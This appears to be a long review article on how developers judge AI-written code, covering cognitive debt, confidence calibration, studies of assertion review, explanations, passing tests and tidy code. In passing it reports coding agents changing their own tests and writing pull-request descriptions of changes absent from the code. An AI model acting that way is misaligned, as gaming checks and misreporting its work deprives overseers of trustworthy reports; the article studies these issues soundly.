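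In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to a web shop, with or without ChatGPT. The students then sketched how the parts of the system fit together and judged statements about the code. Those without AI scored 0.62 out of 1, and those with it scored 0.59. With 10 or 11 students in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a gap as large as the one between agent and chatbot users in Balepur's study.

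Alakmeh and colleagues argue that averages conceal differences in how much people depend on AI. They classed eight students as "AI-steered", meaning that they couldn't reliably understand the system or plan the change without AI. These students averaged 0.36, about half the score of the others, partly because the researchers used the comprehension answers and sketches to sort people into groups. The same eight were also the least confident that they could make a similar change, averaging 1.88 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the three most capable students. At least in this small group, then, the students who understood least did not rate their own ability highly.

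### Cognitive debt

Programmers and researchers have begun to call this shortfall in understanding "cognitive debt". The metaphor goes back to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing money, because the team saves time now but has more work to do later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) applies the idea to a team that gradually loses its shared understanding of a system. A 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues used the term differently, for reduced mental engagement among people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

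Oertel and colleagues define it as one person having too little understanding of a system to carry out a particular task. This definition suits approval best because some changes take much more understanding to judge than others.

The term "cognitive debt" covers both people who know about their debt and people who don't. Eleven of Oertel's participants took it on knowingly, saying they were more comfortable leaving work to an AI model if the work was simple, uncritical or easy to check. Practitioners in a review that Oertel and colleagues cite also describe debt that builds up unnoticed, and overconfidence could well be a cause. Evidence of cognitive debt therefore shows that someone lacks understanding, but not that they think they understand.

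Oertel's figures also suggest why the debt can be easy to overlook. The AI chat cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15, and searching the generated code for errors took only half a minute longer than searching self-written code. But the share of missed errors was higher for generated code, at 20% compared with 11.5%, and outside an experiment nobody tells developers which errors they missed.

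### From prompting to reviewing

In all these experiments, participants who used AI had asked for the code themselves. They knew the problem, chose the prompts and saw the code develop. A developer who answers an agent's permission prompts is in a similar position, at least at the start of a session. A colleague who opens the finished pull request lacks that background and may have more in common with Oertel's participants when they faced unseen code. In that code, they found only two-thirds of the errors, took about twice as long per error as in generated code, and were wrong in about one of every eight markings.

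The comparison is loose. Reviewers often know the surrounding codebase, which should help them, while Oertel's participants had at least read the task description beforehand. More importantly, Oertel and colleagues did not ask people to rate their understanding of the unseen code, so the experiment shows that performance drops when people work with code they haven't seen before, but not whether their confidence drops too. People may well be less confident that they understand a stranger's code than code they prompted for, or they may judge it by its appearance. One participant found the unseen code easier to understand than the generated code and cited it as an example of how much clearer human-written code is, although an AI model had written both.

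Participants also knew that the code contained errors, and their only task was to find them. Approvers mostly see good proposals, and nobody tells them which ones are bad. An approver's catch rate could therefore be much lower than 66.9%. The errors were also visible in the method on the screen, whereas a bad retry limit can cause failures three services away.

The students with the agent in Balepur's study could accept or reject its edits. Seven of them accepted changes file by file at some point, and they averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Six let edits through automatically by typing their next prompt, and they averaged 62%. The first group already had somewhat better web-development skills, so the difference can't all be attributed to reviewing. Even that group scored below the average of the students who had written or adapted their own code. People seem to know less about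 code they read before accepting than about code they wrote.

Participants may also have judged their own understanding better because they spent time on their programs. They worked on each task for between a few minutes and more than an hour, and many saw their program fail. Five of Oertel's participants said their own mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted errors. Such setbacks could correct people who overestimate their understanding, much as a failed explanation does, but an approver who decides within seconds doesn't experience them. Approvers may therefore not have the partial self-knowledge found in these studies, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

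Better AI could widen or narrow the gap. Participants in these studies used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen3-32B, all far weaker than the agents of late 2026. In ten trial runs, the model in Oertel's study never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone, so participants had to work out what was wrong. When a model succeeds at once, people skip that work and don't learn from it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less with agents than with chat assistants for the same reason. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might also write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to follow.

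Most participants were students, and the evidence on whether professionals would do better is mixed. In Oertel's experiment, people who rated their coding skill higher found errors faster, but each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per error. Shen and Tamkin found lower average scores with AI at every level of experience, though some of their subgroups were very small.

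The tasks in Oertel's study were small. Each solution was a single method that a person could read within a couple of minutes. Three participants thought the small size was why they noticed little or no difference between their own code and the generated code, and they expected the difference to grow with the size of the program.

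## Whether confidence tracks correctness when programmers judge AI output

In experiments by Oertel, Balepur and their colleagues, developers rated how well they understood a whole program, and their ratings were partly accurate. But an approver needs to know which individual verdicts are likely to be wrong. Someone who handles thirty proposals in an afternoon can check only a few thoroughly, and will choose the right ones only if they feel less sure about the verdicts they got wrong.

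### Comparing confidence with correctness

Suppose an approver judges ten proposals and says each time how likely her verdict is to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. She says 90% for five of them and is right on four, and says 70% for the other five and is right on three.

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share correct

Her mean confidence is 80% and she is right 70% of the time, so she is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A calibration curve plots the share of correct verdicts at each level of stated confidence. If she were perfectly calibrated, the verdicts she gave with 90% confidence would be right 90% of the time. They are right 80% of the time, and those she gave with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time, so her curve is 10 percentage points too low at both levels.

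The Brier score puts a penalty on each verdict and takes the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of verdicts, p is the stated probability of being right, and o is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a right verdict and 0.81 for a wrong one. Her ten penalties add up to 2.10, so her score is 0.21. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

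Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Her confidence averages 81.4% when she is right and 76.7% when she is wrong, a difference of 4.8 points. A colleague who judges the same proposals, says 70% every time and is right on seven of them looks quite different:

| | Approver | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 0 |
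| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 4.8 points | 0 |

The colleague is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't indicate which three verdicts are wrong. The approver is overconfident, but rechecking only her 70% verdicts would cover two of her three mistakes. Their Brier scores are equal because her overconfidence adds 0.01 to her score and her discrimination subtracts 0.01. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which applies the same distinction to AI models, adds that discrimination depends heavily on skill at the task itself. A person who can barely tell good changes from bad ones has little basis for being more confident in some verdicts than in others.

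### Hard tasks, easy tasks and three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence." Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too certain that a belief is accurate. For example, when researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

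Approving or rejecting a change is a yes-or-no judgement, and in such judgements overestimation and overprecision can't be told apart. Someone who felt sure that their verdict was wrong would switch to the opposite one, so too much certainty always shows up as too high an estimate of one's own accuracy. The subtraction above therefore measures both. Overplacement is separate and would affect, for instance, whether an approver thinks a colleague would judge the change better.

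People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy show that it can arise without any bias. People have only a rough impression of how well they did, so it makes sense for them to combine it with what they expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight on the expectation, w, lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose a reviewer expects to find 70% of the errors in a piece of code and gives her expectation and her impression equal weight. If the code is hard and she finds 40%, her impression will on average be 40% and her estimate 55%, which is 15 points too high. If the code is easy and she finds 90%, her estimate will on average be 80%, which is 10 points too low.

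A researcher who tests programmers only on hard code will therefore probably find overestimation, even in people who reason well. The overestimation still matters, because a bad change with no visible fault is hard to judge. An approver's confidence can be about right on average, or even too low, and still be too high on the changes that matter most.

### An experiment with AI-written assertions

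Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recorded programmers' verdicts on assertions and their confidence in those verdicts. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold. The assertions in this experiment checked what a function returned. Some researchers have proposed that programmers review short checks like these instead of all the code an AI system writes, which only works if programmers can tell correct checks from faulty ones.

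The 86 participants all knew the programming language Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. The researchers took 26 small functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI developed for testing code-writing models. Each function came with a description and two AI-written assertions. The correct assertion never raised an error when the function's output was right, and the incorrect one did so in at least one case. An assertion could appear without a comment or with one of four kinds of comment in plain English:

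- an exact comment, which matched the assertion
- an over-specified comment, which added a requirement that the assertion did not check
- an under-specified comment, which left out a requirement that it did check
- an incorrect comment, which did both.

This made 26 × 2 × 5 = 260 combinations, and each participant saw ten. They assumed that the function itself worked, decided whether the assertion was correct, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped anyone who failed one of three attention checks and any answer that took less than 20 seconds.

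Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

The largest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With simpler names, its incorrect assertion reads:

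```
assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps every element that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. The number 1 meets both conditions but occurs twice in the first list, so the assertion keeps it twice. It then compares [1, 1] with the function's correct result, [1], and raises an error. The exactly-once condition counts occurrences in the result, not in the first list, so it doesn't prevent repeats, although it looks as if it does. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion for this function, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that anything was wrong.

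Inattention alone doesn't seem to explain these mistakes. People who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion spent an average of 97 seconds on it, which is ample time to read one line and a short function. Those who caught the fault spent 123 seconds. With correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). Kaufman and colleagues conclude that finding errors takes effort. People could also have spent the extra 26 seconds confirming a fault they already suspected, as programmers in a follow-up study often did by looking for a counterexample. If so, telling approvers to take longer might not help much.

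Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of AI models predicted accuracy. Participants also rated how completely each assertion captured what the function does, and gave correct assertions 2.66 on average and incorrect ones 2.35. So they had some sense that the incorrect assertions were worse, but this did not make them less confident in their verdicts.

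### Comments and ways of reasoning

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments did not improve accuracy over no comment. Vague (under-specified) comments made people less accurate than exact ones did (p = 0.037). Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with a vague comment and 62.7% with none. Yet they were more confident with a vague comment (an average of 4.25, versus 3.99 without one) and spent about 17 seconds longer on the question.

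A vague comment for the common-elements function might accurately describe the results as sorted and coming from both lists, but omit that they must be unique. A reader who sees that the comment matches the code may take this as evidence that the assertion is correct. The loss of accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence (p = 0.005), because its p-value of 0.037 is modest and the researchers compared several kinds of comment.

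In the follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, which gave 50 responses. In 31 of them, the programmer read the description or comment first and then looked at the code for confirmation. Kaufman and colleagues identified five ways of reaching a verdict:

- comparing the assertion with the function clause by clause
- tracing the data through the logic
- trying an example that should pass
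- trying an example that should fail
- going by intuition.

Comparing clauses works well when the code omits a requirement. One incorrect assertion did not check that three numbers were integers, and programmers spotted this by going down the list of requirements. The method helps much less with the common-elements assertion, where every requirement seems to have its own piece of code but one piece does the wrong thing.

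A failing example would expose that kind of fault. But in 14 of the 18 cases where programmers tried one and judged the assertion incorrect, they used it to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone who feels sure that an assertion is correct lacks that reason to try one. Intuition played a part in 12 responses, and those included 7 of the 11 wrong responses in the whole follow-up.

### Poor sensitivity and a lean towards accepting

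People can miss faulty assertions because they can't tell them from sound ones, or because they accept whenever they are in doubt. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that every assertion seems wrong to the reader to some degree, and that the reader rejects it if it seems wrong enough. Faulty assertions seem more wrong on average, but the bell curves of how wrong faulty and sound assertions seem overlap.

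In this experiment the catch rate was 0.49. The false alarm rate was 0.26, because participants rejected 26.1% of the correct assertions. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate) = −0.03 − (−0.64) ≈ 0.6

A d′ of 0 means a person does no better than guessing. At 0.6, a person who saw a correct assertion and a faulty one side by side would pick out the faulty one about two times in three.

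The lean, written c, shows how far the reader's threshold for rejecting lies from the neutral point halfway between the curves:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ≈ 0.33

A positive value means that people needed more evidence to reject than to accept. With the same sensitivity and no lean toward accepting, they would have caught about 62% of the faulty assertions and wrongly rejected about 38% of the sound ones. Overall accuracy would have been 62% instead of 61%, so weak sensitivity was the larger problem. The lean mostly affected which mistakes people made. The safety implications of such rates depend on how many proposals are bad, and half of the assertions here were faulty.

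Results differ widely between functions, which the overall averages don't show. Kaufman and colleagues give separate results for the functions in the follow-up. The table shows the sensitivity for four of them, calculated with the same formula.

| What the function does | Incorrect assertion rejected | Correct assertion rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds common elements | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
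| Checks for two numbers close together | 18% | 23% | −0.2 |
| Matches brackets | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |
| Checks three integers | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |
| All 26 functions | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |

People accepted nearly every assertion for the common-elements function and rejected nearly every one for the bracket-matching function, whether or not the assertion was correct. They seem to have reacted to how the code looked. Each of these percentages is based on only about a dozen judgements, and the researchers picked the first three functions because their results were lopsided. But the results for the bracket-matching function show that people do not always accept AI output.

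### Whether this is overconfidence

The paper's title calls programmers overconfident, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the data support. A rating of 4 out of 5 might mean 80% confidence if 0 means certainly wrong, or 90% if 0 means a pure guess. Accuracy was about 61%, so the excess would be 19 or 29 points. A participant who used 4 to mean "more likely than not" might not be overconfident at all. Few people probably use the scale that way, so some overconfidence is likely, but nobody can work out its size from these ratings.

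A fair test of calibration has to group verdicts by something people know when they judge, such as the verdict itself. Comparing the confidence ratings with the 49% accuracy on incorrect assertions doesn't do this, because people don't know beforehand which assertions are incorrect. Someone who accepts 100 assertions, is 75% sure of each, and is right about 75 of them is perfectly calibrated, but is wrong about all 25 incorrect ones. Grouped by verdict, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, participants' acceptances were right about 59% of the time and their rejections about 65%.

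The experiment does show poor discrimination, which can be measured without a probability scale. Participants felt about equally sure of their right and wrong verdicts, so an approver like them could not use confidence to decide what to check again. They lacked the partial sense of their own accuracy that developers had after working on their own programs, perhaps because the participants spent only about two minutes on a line they had never seen.

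The gap between correct and incorrect assertions is an exploratory finding, because the researchers set out to study comments and noticed it only during early analysis. It is still large and very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both several generations old, wrote the assertions, and the researchers kept only functions for which a model had made a nontrivial logical mistake. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to newer models because they concern human understanding. This is reasonable for a given mistake, but newer models may make different ones. The experiment also had no assertions written by people, so it can't show whether programmers are especially trusting of AI or would have done just as badly with a colleague's work.

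Few other recent studies compare reviewers' confidence with the errors they catch in AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), on AI-authored pull requests, lists reviewers' calibration for future research. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) examines where confidence comes from. Scientists reported how they had checked a piece of AI-written code, such as by running or reading it, and how confident they were in their evaluation. Their confidence was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it, opinions they may have held before they looked at the code. The survey did not measure whether their evaluations were correct.

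### Beliefs about security

An older experiment avoids the problem of rating scales by comparing two groups. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students. They randomly assigned 33 to use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without it. People with the assistant produced fewer secure solutions on four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed. For example, 21% of those with AI encrypted a text securely, compared with 43% of those without it, and 12% securely kept a program inside one folder, compared with 29%. Yet on every task, the people with AI rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. If one group does worse and rates itself higher, at least one of the groups is misjudging its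 work, whatever the numbers on the scale mean.

The experiment was small, and some of its most quoted comparisons are statistically weak. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference in security between people with and without AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those with AI rated its security at 3.5 on average and those without AI rated it at 2.0, but the latter group had only two people.

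Two experiments from 2026 did not reproduce the pattern. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. Of five security checks, working solutions passed an average of 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, differences that could be due to chance. Developers' average ratings of the security of their own work rose in the same order, from 5.23 to 5.41 and 5.48, though Jost and colleagues did not test whether these small differences were statistically significant.

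All three groups still failed more than half of the checks while rating their security fairly high, which suggests that developers misjudge security with or without AI. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, found much the same with 44 professional developers, who each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and one without. The participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but nobody wrote a fully secure solution. After each task, they said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely:

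| Task | Disagreed, without Copilot | Disagreed, with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection to a server | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Access to a user's Gmail inbox | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Fewer people recognised their code as insecure when they had used Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard was also strict, since one omission made a solution insecure and a "neutral" answer did not count as recognising a problem. Because no solution was secure, the experiment could not test whether developers were more confident when their code was secure than when it wasn't.

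Developers sometimes accept insecure code without being overconfident. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 developers said they did not fully trust AI with security, yet none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out.

### Felt speed

Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually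 took 19% longer when they could use AI.

A person can misjudge their speed and still be right about how well they understand something. The trial is still relevant because it shows that experience may do little to correct a mistaken impression. The developers spent about two hours on the average task, and their estimate barely changed. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both ways, so they never saw how long it would have taken otherwise. Approvers similarly seldom learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

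METR (2026) thinks the slowdown had likely become a speedup by early 2026. In its second experiment, published in February 2026 and using newer tools, ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both estimates were also consistent with no speedup. METR calls the results "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason, probably the ones where AI would have helped most.

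The update has no new comparison between felt and measured speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that the reported effects were that large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI raised the value of their work, possibly because they had in mind the earlier gap between felt and measured speed.

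## How explanations, passing tests and polished code raise confidence

A proposed change usually comes with the agent's description of what it did and a list of passing tests, and the code is often as tidy as an experienced programmer's. All of these can make an approver more confident, but they improve the decision only if they raise confidence more often for good changes than for bad ones.

### Explanations and the feeling of understanding

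*Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment with 102 university students that tested whether chatbot explanations enlarge the illusion of explanatory depth. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT the questions and received answers the researchers had checked in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. The gap between the students' predictions and their later ratings was widest in the chatbot group.

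This experiment did measure understanding, because raters scored the written explanations. The chatbot group's explanations were less accurate than those of students who received the same texts directly, so the way students got the texts must have mattered. Perhaps the chatbot group read less closely because they felt they could always ask again. The wide gap may then have come more from poor explanations than from inflated predictions, with students not noticing how little they had taken in. An approver who asks an agent what a change does is much like these students, except that nobody has checked the agent's answer beforehand.

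An older study shows how long such a feeling can last. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people without technical training to work out how an AI system predicted whether borrowers would default. Each loan request came with a predicted risk, and coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower, such as the number of dependants, had raised or lowered it. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

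| Rating given after | Online (107 people) | Supervised by video (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing out how the system works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Predicting the system's output in eight cases | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On the eight test questions, the online group averaged 2.66 right answers and the supervised group 2.85. Guessing would have averaged 1.86, so both groups had learned something, though not much. Writing an explanation lowered ratings in the supervised group, as in the original experiments with household devices, but it had no clear effect online, where people spent about seven minutes on it instead of eleven. The online group's ratings stayed high until people saw how many answers they got wrong. Approvers usually work unsupervised and in a hurry, and they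 seldom get a score that shows them their mistakes.

The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is weaker evidence that explanations inflate confidence. Everyone saw the explanations second, so the extra time could have raised the ratings. Nobody took a test before seeing the explanations, so people's understanding may have improved along with their ratings.

The same doubt applies more strongly to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), in which 128 people saw charts of how AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without a written explanation by a recent OpenAI model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their ratings of trust by 0.26. The rise in trust was largely associated with the rise in felt understanding. The study did not test what people understood, so their higher ratings may have been justified.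 Ratings rose most among those with the least experience of such charts, perhaps because they had the most to learn or were the least able to spot a poor explanation.

Explanations can also make a faulty system look better than it is. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave an AI system black-and-white versions of pictures that 160 participants saw in colour. Its explanations still mentioned colours, for example by describing trees as green. Participants who read the explanations rated the system as more competent, whether it had received the pictures in colour or in black and white, although the researchers had hoped the explanations would reveal the fault.

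### Explanations of code changes

More detailed explanations can raise people's trust in an AI code reviewer without making them follow its recommendations more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people decide on nine real changes to a Python project. An AI reviewer recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with comments and notes inside the diff. They trusted the version with notes most (3.99 out of 5), but followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw comments without notes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gave people more to question. They did not examine whether participants caught wrong recommendations, so the 89% may include many cases in which participants followed bad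 advice.

An agent's description can also be false. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 agent-written pull requests, or 1.7%. The most common problem was that the agent described changes that were not in the code. Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Some reviewers presumably noticed the mismatch, though these pull requests may have had other faults.

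That 1.7% does not include descriptions that are true but leave out what matters. "Raises the retry limit from 3 to 10" matches the shop's diff exactly but omits the 1,331 attempts. An approver who sees that the description and diff match may conclude that the change is safe. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, plain-English explanations gave programmers no overall benefit, even for single assertions.

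### What a passing test shows

A test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose an agent writes a function for the shop that works out how many attempts one click can cause when several levels of the system retry:

```
def max_attempts(retries, levels):
    return (retries + 1) * levels

assert max_attempts(5, 1) == 6
assert max_attempts(1, 2) == 4
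```

The function is wrong because attempts multiply from level to level, so it should raise (retries + 1) to the power of the number of levels. For ten retries at three levels, it returns 33 instead of 1,331. Both tests pass anyway, because 6 × 1 equals 6¹ and 2 × 2 equals 2². They also run every line of the function, so a coverage report, which gives the share of code that the tests have run, would show 100%.

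A passing test shows that the code gave the expected results for the inputs tried, under the test's conditions. It doesn't show what happens with other inputs or whether the expected results were right. An agent that mistakenly adds attempts across levels instead of multiplying them could write a test that expects 12 attempts from three retries at each of three levels. That test would pass, although the right answer is 64 (4 × 4 × 4). *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that agents guess at unstated intentions and may change their own tests.

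The more often bad changes pass the tests, the less a pass should reassure an approver. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are bad and all the good ones pass. If 4 bad ones also pass, 4 of the 94 passing proposals are bad, or about 4%. If 9 bad ones pass, the share is 9 of 99, or about 9%, barely below the 10% before testing. Agents move the results towards the second case when they keep revising until every test passes. The revisions remove the faults that the tests can detect, so the proposals may well be better overall. But the remaining faults are the ones the tests miss, so a pass no longer helps the approver find them.

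Developers rely on tests most when the code is hard to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 users of coding agents, most with at least seven years of programming experience. The interviewees found agents' code difficult to review because there was so much of it and they had not written it. One called their understanding of it "very surface level". Several used passing tests as a substitute for reading the code. One agreed on test cases with the agent and had it show the results, which were easier to go through than the code.

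Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as treating passing tests as a guarantee of correctness. Some of the developers were more careful and said the method was only as good as the tests. One thought that people could stop reading the code only if they took full responsibility for the test cases. These developers knew they were relying on the quality of the tests, and their confidence may have been justified.

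Developers in the interviews also used other substitutes for close reading. They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, skimmed its summaries, and trusted it more in areas they did not know. One gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers to the same prompt, although two models can share a mistake. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they were no judge of Go. Because they lacked the knowledge to tell whether the code was right, they relied on its appearance and the fact that it ran.

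Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because AI produces more output than anyone can read. They did not check the developers' code, so the interviews can't show how often the shortcuts failed. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agents' code, while 56% said they inspected diffs and 63% said they compared the result with the requirements. By their own account, then, many people use tests as one check among several.

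### Polished code

Reviewers can treat untidy code as a sign of possible mistakes. A programmer in a hurry may leave inconsistent names, odd formatting and forgotten debugging lines, and may have been careless about the logic too. This sign is useful only if faulty changes look untidy more often than sound ones. AI models tend to produce conventional names and layout whether or not the logic is right, so tidiness is now only weak evidence that a change was made carefully.

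*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyses posts and articles by programmers, who say that tidy code makes reviewers read less closely and also hides faults from those who do read closely, because a wrong line looks like every other line. This can make reviewers overconfident, since they have made an effort and found nothing.

The evidence for both effects is practitioners' opinion, not measurement. The survey by Wu and colleagues comes a little closer to measuring them, with 51% of developers saying that problems in plausible-looking code are hard to spot. But these developers know about the difficulty, which may protect them from overconfidence. The theory built from the practitioners' posts also describes some reviewers who treat AI code like the work of a confident but only moderately competent junior colleague, and so read every line. Seeing an AI model give different answers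 to the same request can encourage this attitude.

Nobody knows which tendency is stronger. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, assumes that people approve agents' code because it looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort, and it concludes that agents should take over reviewing. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Polish may also help reviewers, because conventional code is easier to follow. A fair experiment would give reviewers sound and faulty changes, each in a tidy and an untidy version. If tidiness raised confidence equally for both and did not change the share of faulty changes they caught, the practitioners' worry would be justified.

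### When an explanation makes checking easier

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will simply accept the answer. The researchers varied both the effort and the benefit in five experiments with 731 people in total.

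Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit, and a fifth of its suggestions were wrong. Some participants also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether the path crossed a wall was much easier there than solving the maze.

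The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. None of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

In these mazes, the explanation always made an error visible, which prose about code rarely does. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations seldom improve the decisions people make with AI because they don't help people verify the answer. In the experiments of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the AI's answer was wrong, people were less accurate if it came with an explanation. People who saw explanations were also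 less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose science and mathematics problems too hard for participants to check. Five groups of 25 people judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
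| The model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the raw reasoning also helped: it led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

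In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. This was the highest rate for any type of explanation, even though a different model had written the reasons afterwards. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

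An explanation can therefore make a check easier, as the drawn path did, or make people feel they no longer need one. For the retry change, a list of every service that reads the settings file, taken directly from the code, would let an approver see in seconds that three levels are involved. A fluent paragraph on why more retries make checkout more reliable would be quicker to read but would give the approver nothing to check.

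## How developers handle agents' requests and code in practice

Explanations and test results can help only approvers who look at them. Evidence from 2026, some of it from companies that sell coding agents, gives a fair idea of how closely developers look at what agents propose. It gives much less information about how well developers understand the proposals and how sure they feel when they approve them.

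### Approval rates for prompts and plans

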